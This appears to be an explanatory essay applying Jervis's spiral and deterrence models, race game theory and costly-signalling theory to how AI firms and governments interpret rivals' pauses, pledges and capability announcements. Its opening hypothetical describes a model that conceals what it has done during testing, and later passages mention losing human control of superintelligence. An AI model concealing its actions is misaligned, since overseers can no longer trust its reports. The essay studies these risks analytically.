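# How Rival AI Developers and Governments Read Each Other's Safety Signals

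## The two readings and the signals they are applied to

AI companies and governments have to act on guesses about one another. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, do not share their training plans with competitors. Governments see only part of what companies do at home and less of what happens abroad. Much of what any of them believes about a rival therefore comes from its safety signals, which are pledges, delays, withheld releases, disclosures and similar acts from which others infer the sender's intentions.

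Suppose a company finishes training a model, finds in testing that the model sometimes conceals what it has done, and announces that it will delay the release by three months. The chief executive of a competing firm could read the same announcement in two ways. Perhaps the company is frightened of what it has built, would have gone slower all along if it had dared, and will keep going slowly if nobody punishes it for doing so. Her firm then has time to spend three months on its own tests. Or perhaps the model is simply late and the company is calling the delay a safety measure. It may even be using the model internally and would be delighted if everyone else stopped. It then makes sense for her firm to ship now and take the company's customers.

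The charitable inference is a spiral reading, the view that the rival acts out of fear, so pressure makes it race harder and reassurance can slow it. The suspicious inference is a deterrence reading, the view that the rival seeks advantage, so it exploits concessions and holds back when met with firmness. Both labels come from Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, who set out the models in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He was writing about states, at a time when the main debate was over what the Soviet Union wanted.

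### Jervis's two models

Both models assume a world with no central authority. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis pointed out that no authority above states can make them keep agreements, so restraint that benefits a state when others reciprocate may bring disaster when they do not. Even states that all want peace can fail to get it. Such states face a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game or stag hunt), in which each side prefers joint restraint but races if it expects the other to race.

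International politics adds the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to be safer make the other side less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought this half correct, because the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

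The spiral model assumes that the rival seeks security and would hold back if others did. Pressure alarms the rival, so it arms. The state applying the pressure is sure of its own good intentions, so it takes the arming as proof of malice and presses harder. Jervis found an example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation objecting to the treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that logic, a Soviet Union that really was frightened could not say so without appearing guilty. Under the spiral model, the recommended response is to conciliate the rival by offering reassurance, meeting legitimate grievances and making cooperation worthwhile.

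The deterrence model assumes that the rival is an opportunist that would use others' restraint to get ahead, so it recommends standing firm and threatening punishment. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explain how punishment and appeasement each backfire when used on the wrong kind of rival. A state that punishes a frightened rival expects its behaviour to improve. When the behaviour gets worse, the state decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more. A state that appeases an opportunist wrongly expects gratitude. The rival instead learns that threats produce concessions, and then wrongly dismisses the state's later warnings.

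The same notes list conditions that make concessions riskier. One is that the thing conceded is cumulative, so that gaining some of it makes it easier to take the rest. AI capability looks cumulative in this sense, because developers increasingly use current models to build the next ones. But the notes also warn that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, and that standing firm against them can be more dangerous than conceding.

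So the disagreement between a conciliator and a hard-liner is mostly about a fact. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis called it more a dispute about states' intentions than one between rival theories. Two people can accept everything above and still disagree about whether to match the invented company's pause, because they disagree about the company's intentions.

A deterrence reading is based on Jervis's deterrence model, which is different from nuclear deterrence and from deterrence as a policy. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, complained that the label leads people to confuse them. Deterrence theory in general includes few assumptions about what a rival is like, but Jervis's model makes five: the rival is highly expansionist, the two sides have few interests in common, the rival knows that you mean it no harm, it takes concessions as weakness, and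 backing down on one issue reduces your credibility on the others. The third assumption is important because a rival that already knows you are harmless has nothing to be reassured about, so any alarm it expresses must be for show.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an example of the policy, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A government could adopt that policy while believing that its rival is merely scared, and the rival could give the decision either a spiral or a deterrence reading.

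### What each mistake costs

| | Reader assumes a security-seeker | Reader assumes an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is a security-seeker** | Correct. Restraint meets restraint and both sides gain time. | Needless race. Pressure frightens the rival into the behaviour the reader expected. |
| **Rival is an opportunist** | Exploitation. The reader gives up ground, and the rival discounts its later warnings. | Correct. Firmness limits the rival, at the price of continued competition. |

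Jervis argues that two states that are content with the status quo but do not understand the security dilemma will end up in more conflict than their interests require. He cites Britain in the 1930s as an example of the opposite error. Partly because of their views about how the First World War began, the British were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they followed a policy suited to that mistaken view of Germany.

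Treating a peaceful rival as an aggressor can do more than waste money, because the rival reacts. People who favour the deterrence reading as a default often consider this the less harmful mistake. Jervis reports the reasoning of Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who favoured building up arms if in doubt, since an aggressive Soviet Union would make them necessary and a peaceful one would make them only a waste of money. In AI, haste can also weaken safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that racing to build superintelligence first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices, with loss of human control over AI as the worst outcome.

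Trusting rivals by default could also be fatal. Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. If they are right, a government might never recover if a rival exploited its pause even once. American advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued in this way, and their opponents replied that the United States had enough of a margin to survive the Soviet Union getting ahead. Neither trust nor distrust is therefore a safe default, since either mistake could be irreversible in the worst case. How much weight each mistake deserves depends on the payoffs, which researchers try to specify with formal race models.

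The table also leaves out two kinds of rival. Glaser argued that Jervis's two models overlook rivals that are both insecure and greedy, which may call for a different policy from the one either model implies. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, added the rival that is purely defensive but cannot be reassured, because technology, shifting power or its own standards of safety make security unattainable. He wrote that conciliating such a state is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. An AI company that wanted nothing but security, yet would feel safe only with a two-year lead, would fit this description, since its security would require everyone else to be insecure.

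A visible race also does not show which row of the table applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, and Jervis thought that the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict of goals. Van Evera makes a related distinction in *Three Types of Spirals*. Some spirals come from the security dilemma itself, where a state knowingly takes measures to protect itself. Two AI developers could therefore race for years while judging each other accurately, and it would be wrong to blame the race on misperception.

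Jervis did think that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because leaders think well of themselves and cannot see how threatening they look. In a later essay, *Psychology and Security*, he noted that each side also tends to blame the other's bad faith when an agreement collapses. These are only informed impressions because, as he conceded, scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurate perceptions are when things go well. He advised choosing policies that mix firmness with reassurance and will not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong, but admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

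### Pledges, pauses and capability announcements

Rivals in AI mostly have three kinds of act to interpret. One is a pledge, which is a statement about future conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He also committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access to an AI company, whether or not competitors did the same. A bare pledge is close to cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. Letting inspectors in moves it towards a costly signal, an act that an insincere sender would find harder, or less worthwhile, than a sincere one.

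A pause is a delay in training or releasing a model, like the invented company's three-month delay. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) counts a developer's readiness to withhold a suspect model, by choice or under legal duty, among the things that decide whether people keep control of it. Unlike a pledge, a pause uses up development time. Its weakness as a signal is that there is little to see. Jervis observed that threatening acts are dramatic, while cooperative ones can pass as "nonevents". American statesmen drew few inferences from the Soviet Union's agreement to the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence. A model that has not appeared is also a nonevent, and a rival cannot easily tell it from a model that is behind schedule.

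A capability announcement is a public claim or demonstration of what a new AI system can do, and rivals may take it as a threat whatever its purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 drew opposite responses in the United States. *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) described the release as "a dangerous inflection point" and repeated President Trump's description of it as a wake-up call. Commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, held that the best Chinese model was still a generation behind, and that even if it had caught up, two evenly matched countries should race less. R1 was evidence of what DeepSeek could build but not of what DeepSeek or Beijing intended, so each side supplied the intention from what it already believed.

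### Who sends and who reads

Companies read other companies, companies and governments read each other, and governments read other governments. Jervis had only the last case in mind, and AI makes it harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as one counts planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead as well as about what each wants. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American sprint risks the needless race in the table's upper right cell. That could change. Jervis noted that a state satisfied today may not be satisfied tomorrow, and cannot bind its successors.

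Companies differ from his states in several ways. A company that pauses can lose customers to rivals within months, whereas a state that pauses an arms programme does not lose its citizens to its neighbours that quickly. Companies also address investors, and a rival may think a message meant for investors is meant for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei has also said that he wants AI companies to compete on safety. A pledge can be both sincere and good for business, so a rival can infer very little about its sincerity from the fact that it is good for business.

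AI companies also hire each other's staff, so they come closer than governments do to reading a rival's private messages. Jervis recalled a historian's remark that Disraeli's government, convinced of Russia's grand ambitions, would almost certainly have been reassured if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. AI companies can hire people who were recently reading the other firm's internal messages. Some employees also speak in public. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned days before Amodei's September essay, saying that the people building these systems earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A rival might take that as the best available evidence of real fear inside the company. Trent, a technology blogger, took the whole sequence as marketing.

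Finally, companies are subject to governments. Two firms in the same country have an authority that can enforce a bargain between them, which Jervis's states lack. That authority can also prevent a bargain, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support. Firms in different countries have no such shared authority, and a foreign reader has to interpret a company together with its home government, which may be sending a different signal. In the month when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the President of the United States was proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

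## Race models: when a rival has reason to hold back

Reassuring a rival can slow it only if it would then rather hold back than race. Modellers can check this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They write down how much each side values each outcome, then work out when holding back is the better choice.

Suppose two AI developers of equal strength must each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

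| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma. A developer that is sure its rival will hold back does best by holding back too (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and one that is sure its rival will race does best by racing (2 instead of 0). Most developers are sure of neither. If the rival holds back with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3.

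A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to race as to hold back will therefore race, although both sides would prefer joint restraint. A signal that raises its estimate of the rival's restraint from 50% to 70% changes its decision, while one that raises the estimate from 10% to 50% does not, even though the shift is larger. Signalling theory addresses which acts can raise trust enough to change the decision.

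If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from holding back at every probability p. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Reassurance is useless here and may do harm, because a rival that believes a promise to hold back will expect to get 5 by racing.

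People often defend racing by arguing that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, presents that argument as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. The argument fits a trust dilemma better. In a prisoner's dilemma, we would build it even if they were certain not to, so their choice wouldn't affect ours. Someone who would stop if the others stopped is in a trust dilemma and doesn't trust the others enough to stop.

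### How much haste hurts the builder

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the main premise of Americans who want to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this premise makes racing dangerous for the racer. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would endanger the country that built it, and the very fast progress probably needed to gain such a large advantage would leave little time to develop controls. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its builders would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

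They assign a payoff of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to restraint alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) By the calculation above, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 1/9 likely to hold back. This is why they think an agreement could survive even if inspectors verified it quite imperfectly. They add that their argument holds even if states only mildly prefer joint restraint. A milder preference leaves the type of game unchanged but raises the threshold. If joint restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the rival has to be more than 1/2 likely to hold back.

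Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state that fears superintelligence could build it anyway. The United States might see a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they would build. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

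The rival case comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It models two countries racing to AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

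If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates improves its odds by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game. The model contains both games, although only one is in the title.

The trust needed to make restraint worthwhile depends heavily on c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating is 2.4. If c is 2, restraint isn't worthwhile at any level of trust. When c is above 2.4, the trust required is the gain divided by c, which is 2/3 when c is 3.6, as in the first example, and 1/10 when c is 24.

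Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, each country benefits from ordinary AI progress. Even when the prize outweighs the danger, two countries can keep to the baseline pace if each would respond to a breach by accelerating permanently. This works when AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries benefit more in the meantime from joint restraint than from joint acceleration. A capability announcement that convinces both countries that AGI is close could therefore end their restraint, even if neither had changed its intentions.

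Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a human check the result. This gives companies that deploy AI agents a private reason to use systems nobody has checked, because they keep the gains while the hidden errors spread through the economy. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each company gains by skipping the checks whether or not its competitors do, so trust between competitors would not help. Catalini, Hui and Wu instead propose liability, which makes the company pay for the harm.

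These models therefore disagree mainly about how likely a rushed system is to harm its own builder. Katzke and Futerman think the builder is in great danger, Catalini and colleagues think most of the harm falls on others, and Abraham and colleagues leave the question open as the parameter c. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

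If the danger is small enough, rivals may face no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a laboratory race game in which two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Playing safe together is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Below that, both players do better if they both race, so reassurance would not give either a reason to hold back.

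### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before states pause. In its model, a state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, giving up speed for maximum safety. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. For two states of equal strength, the formulas give these thresholds.

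| | Cost above which pausing pays if the rival pauses | Cost above which pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, more capable state usually wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, more capable state usually wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Above the second, both pause even without trust. Between the two, they face a trust dilemma, and this is the range in which signals matter. It is wide in the top row and narrow in the middle row.

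The bottom row matters because experts disagree about how much the loser of a race would keep. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a state could survive losing the race, which makes restraint easier. But leaders may not believe this. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

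Roussel and colleagues' fourth world, which they call subversion, occurs when one state is far ahead. The leader is willing to pause, but the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and races. Both states value every outcome identically in this model, so the laggard races because of its position, not because it is greedier. A leader that paused sincerely and then saw its rival speed up might wrongly adopt the deterrence reading and see its rival as greedy, but it would be right to expect no restraint in return.

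### Why two security-seekers can race

Real rivals do not know each other's payoffs. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, turned Jervis's spiral into a formal model by adding this uncertainty. Each state is either greedy or a security-seeker, and each gathers unreliable intelligence about which kind the other is. Neither sees the other's intelligence, so neither knows how frightened the other is. Each state chooses whether to arm, sees whether the other armed, and then chooses whether to attack.

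In one of the model's equilibria (sets of choices that no side would change alone), security-seekers that trust the other side do not arm, but frightened security-seekers and greedy states do. Anyone who sees a state arming cannot tell whether it is frightened or greedy, and so rationally becomes more suspicious. Kydd showed that the spiral can happen without the psychological bias that other accounts blame for it.

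Two peaceful rivals can end up racing under the 2/3 threshold from the first example, where holding back is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose each developer thinks the other is 80% likely to be a security-seeker, but also thinks that half of all security-seekers are too frightened to hold back. The chance of restraint is then only 40%, so both race. Greedy developers always race and half the security-seekers do, so seeing the other race raises each developer's estimate that its rival is greedy from 20% to one third. Even if every security-seeker then lost its fear, the chance of restraint would be exactly 2/3, and holding back would only break even.

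The less frightening a developer thinks it is, the more suspicious it becomes when a rival races. If it believes that only one security-seeker in ten could be afraid of it, it should conclude from the race that the rival is 71% likely to be greedy. If it believes that every security-seeker is afraid of it, its estimate should stay at 20%. Acheson's remark about the guilty fleeing follows the same logic. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, separate three sources of conflict: uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. Acheson was wrong about what the Soviets believed, and better intelligence about their forces would not have corrected that mistake.

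Race models differ on who is likely to hold back first. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which racing and war are expensive, are especially likely to refrain from arming to signal good intentions. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply the reverse, since a clear leader loses little by pausing, while a laggard can lose its only chance. If their model fits AI better, the most credible early restraint should come from the leader, though laggards also have the most reason to resent a leader's call for everyone to stop.

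### What rivals know about each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because the teams skimp on safety.

Roussel and colleagues suspect that their own model behaves similarly, and an example supports this. In the winner-takes-all race in the top row of the table, suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning if both go at the same pace, and the loss from catastrophe is 2. If neither state knows which is ahead, each will match the other's pause as long as that loss is above about 1.4, so a joint pause can hold. If both know, the state that is behind will match a pause only if the loss is above 2.8. It therefore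 races, and so does the leader, whose lead is too small to be safe.

More knowledge of the gap between rivals helps when the gap turns out to be large, but it is dangerous when the race turns out to be close. If the lead is large enough to give the leader a 95% chance of winning at equal pace, a leader that knows this pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races but wins only about 18% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is under 3%, compared with 15% if both race.

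Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing whether it is holding back. In a trust dilemma, a developer or government has reason to hold back if it sees that its rival has done so. Abraham and colleagues make the related point that, in long races, the threat to punish a breach works only if countries can detect one. An embedded evaluator who confirmed that a company had paused, but did not reveal how good its models were, would give rivals the useful information without the dangerous part, though the two may be hard to separate in practice.

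The effect of information is thus not settled in general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies incomplete information in races between states, and Abraham and colleagues cite it among research on how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation. Policy writers are also divided. In the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity about what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger because competitors are already cutting corners. Kreps's argument holds only if the race becomes more transparent as it speeds up, but competition gives developers reasons to hide their progress.

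### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, the policy of preventive sabotage proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is meant to avoid the problem of trust. It is based on the deterrence reading, in which a rival would take dominance if it could, and it relies on making the attempt fail.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint 4. Suppose a developer that races alone has probability q of losing its project to sabotage and getting 0. Its expected payoff is then 5(1 − q), which is below 4 when q is above 1/5. A fairly modest threat of sabotage can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which signals of restraint matter again.

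Saboteurs may also mistakenly hit a developer that was holding back. If the probability of this is f, restraint is worth 4(1 − f), and the threat of sabotage works only if this exceeds the value of racing, 5(1 − q). When q is 1/2, f must be below 3/8. If saboteurs are as likely to hit developers that hold back as those that race, the threat gives no developer a reason to hold back.

One objection is that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They also doubt that cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. However, they allow that a state might take that risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Kreps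 and Brundage, adds that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which weakens any threat to retaliate.

Katzke and Futerman offer a reply, although they were defending arms control, not sabotage. They think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because outsiders can monitor its energy use, supply chains, construction and researchers. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe counter that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that monitoring would have to intrude on a state's military and economic secrets.

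The reply answers only part of the objection. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is. To avoid attacking an ordinary company or acting too late, a saboteur also needs to know whether the data centre is training a model meant to achieve dominance or serving chatbot customers, and how close the bid for dominance is to succeeding. The threat of sabotage also gives a frightened developer a new reason to conceal its work, which makes mistakes more likely. Katzke and Futerman count the prospect of such attacks among the dangers of a race, but they also think it may be enough to enforce an agreement, so their view on this point is close to that of the advocates of sabotage.

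### Where the payoffs come from

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% risk after reviewing surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction were around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. Using 5% instead raises the first threshold in the top row of the table from 1.6 to 2.9. That change would move a government that found catastrophe twice as bad as victory was good from a trust dilemma to a certain race, and expert estimates of the risk differ by more than the gap between 5% and 15%.

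Abraham and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, simplify by treating each country as a single actor facing one rival, although American policy also depends on elections and companies. A model with these assumptions can show that restraint would be rational under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold.

Observers cannot tell from a race alone which game developers are playing. The developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, they may be in a trust dilemma but lack trust, or they may both simply prefer to race. Both dilemma models also assume that the two sides agree about the danger, so they leave out the common case of a rival that thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Such a developer races without being frightened or especially greedy. Evidence that its own system could harm it might slow it down, but promises of restraint will not, and threats may only convince it that it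 has an enemy.

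## Signalling theory: which safety signals should be believed

A developer in the trust dilemma described above should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. Whether a safety signal can raise its estimate that far depends on how likely a rival that would not hold back is to send the same signal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters.

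Suppose an executive thinks a rival company is equally likely to be a security-seeker or an opportunist. The company then publishes a statement promising to put safety first. She estimates that 95% of security-seekers would publish such a statement, but so would 90% of opportunists, because they give up nothing by doing so. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 95 security-seekers and 90 opportunists would publish it, so the chance that this company is a security-seeker is 95/185, or about 0.51.

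Now suppose the company instead delays its best model for three months and loses sales. She thinks 60% of security-seekers would accept the loss, but only 20% of opportunists would. Her estimate rises to 60/80, or 0.75, which is above the threshold.

| What the rival does | Security-seekers who would do it | Opportunists who would do it | Reader's estimate before | Reader's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
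| Publishes a safety statement | 95% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Delays a model and loses sales | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Delays a model and wins customers by it | 60% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Delays a model and loses sales, before a suspicious reader | 60% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

How much she changes her estimate depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 3 for the expensive delay and barely above 1 for the statement. A more expensive delay is not more convincing unless it raises that ratio. If a delay were so painful that only 6% of security-seekers and 2% of opportunists would accept it, the ratio would still be 3, so it would convince her no more, and she would hardly ever see one. If a delay wins customers, more opportunists copy it, so she should give the company little credit even if it is sincere.

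A reader who starts with a 0.1 probability that a rival is a security-seeker would need to see something that security-seekers are 18 times as likely to do as opportunists to reach the 2/3 threshold. Three expensive delays would be enough if each were independent evidence. But an opportunist that delays once to look trustworthy has a reason to delay again, so later delays are weaker evidence. Two readers with different starting beliefs can therefore observe the same delay accurately, reason correctly, and end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

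The same arithmetic applies when a company sends no signal. If 5% of security-seekers and 10% of opportunists would not publish the routine safety statement, the executive's estimate that a silent company is a security-seeker should fall from 0.5 to 1/3. Readers therefore learn quite a lot from a refusal to make a routine pledge, although they learn almost nothing from the pledge itself. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the general point that the content of a signal depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it sent.

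A security-seeker may still race out of fear, so an estimate of 0.75 that the rival is one does not mean it is 75% likely to hold back. If opportunists always race, 0.75 clears the threshold only when at least eight in nine security-seekers would hold back. The percentages are also invented, since nobody has counted how many opportunists would delay a model. Executives who disagree about how to interpret a rival's delay may be disagreeing about that share.

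### Four kinds of cost

Economists formalised the theory of costly signals in the 1970s, and political scientists later adapted it to threats between states. The economist Thomas Schelling had already proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands, according to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) contrasts tying hands, where a leader suffers politically later for breaking a commitment, with sinking costs, where the leader spends money at once, for example by mobilising troops.

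*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these two differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining those differences gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to apply all four to AI. The table adapts its examples.

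| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | **Sunk cost.** A company builds a large facility for testing models. | **Reducible cost.** A company invests in models whose workings people can inspect, and earns the money back if it uses them carefully. |
| **Paid later** | **Installment cost.** A data centre's owner accepts years of accounting for how it uses its chips. | **Tying hands.** A company publicly commits to test its models and loses face if it does not. |

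An honest sender loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks its promise. But the method works only if somebody notices a breach and punishes it. In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it commits the company only to matching competitors' safety efforts. The Next Web reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." A security-seeker in a trust dilemma would reason this way, but an opportunist would give the same explanation. Either way, a rival that had relied on the earlier policy would have learned that it bound the company only loosely.

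A sunk cost is informative when an insincere sender would rather have spent the money on something else. A testing facility is a doubtful case because it also helps a company find faults in its products, so an opportunist might build one anyway. CSET's other examples include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. Complying with a legal requirement shows little about a company's intentions because the company has no choice, though the government may have shown something about its own intentions by imposing it.

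Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it for decades are installments. Some installments are inescapable, but the sender can stop paying others, such as an AI company's delay with no announced end, and a reader has to guess how long those will continue. *Decoding Intentions* classed Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model as an installment cost because the company gave up revenue it could not recover. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Amodei has since said that the company held the model back to avoid setting off an arms race. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, called it a positive sign and added that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*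 (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees companies will take enough time.

A reducible cost is one the sender bears up front and partly recovers by doing what it said it would do. Quek's standard example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they make war less terrible for that government, so its threat to fight is more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, which had the same effect. For a promise of restraint, the sender must instead recover the cost by not attacking or not racing. Research into inspecting models fits this only partly, because a company that rushes its products out can use the research too.

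Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read about an invented country that threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for a no-cost threat, 2.99 for a low-cost one and 4.27 for a high-cost one. Tied hands and installments produced the same pattern, with low-cost threats no more credible than no-cost ones. A low cost helped only when it was reducible, and in that case ratings rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost increased. The participants judged threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. If they judge both the same way, a company that makes a small sacrifice for safety may not become more credible unless it can recover the sacrifice by keeping its word.

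Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Fearon's model implied that leaders never bluff with a costly signal, though he admitted that this does not fit every case. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since it makes victory more likely, and showed that leaders can bluff with such a signal.

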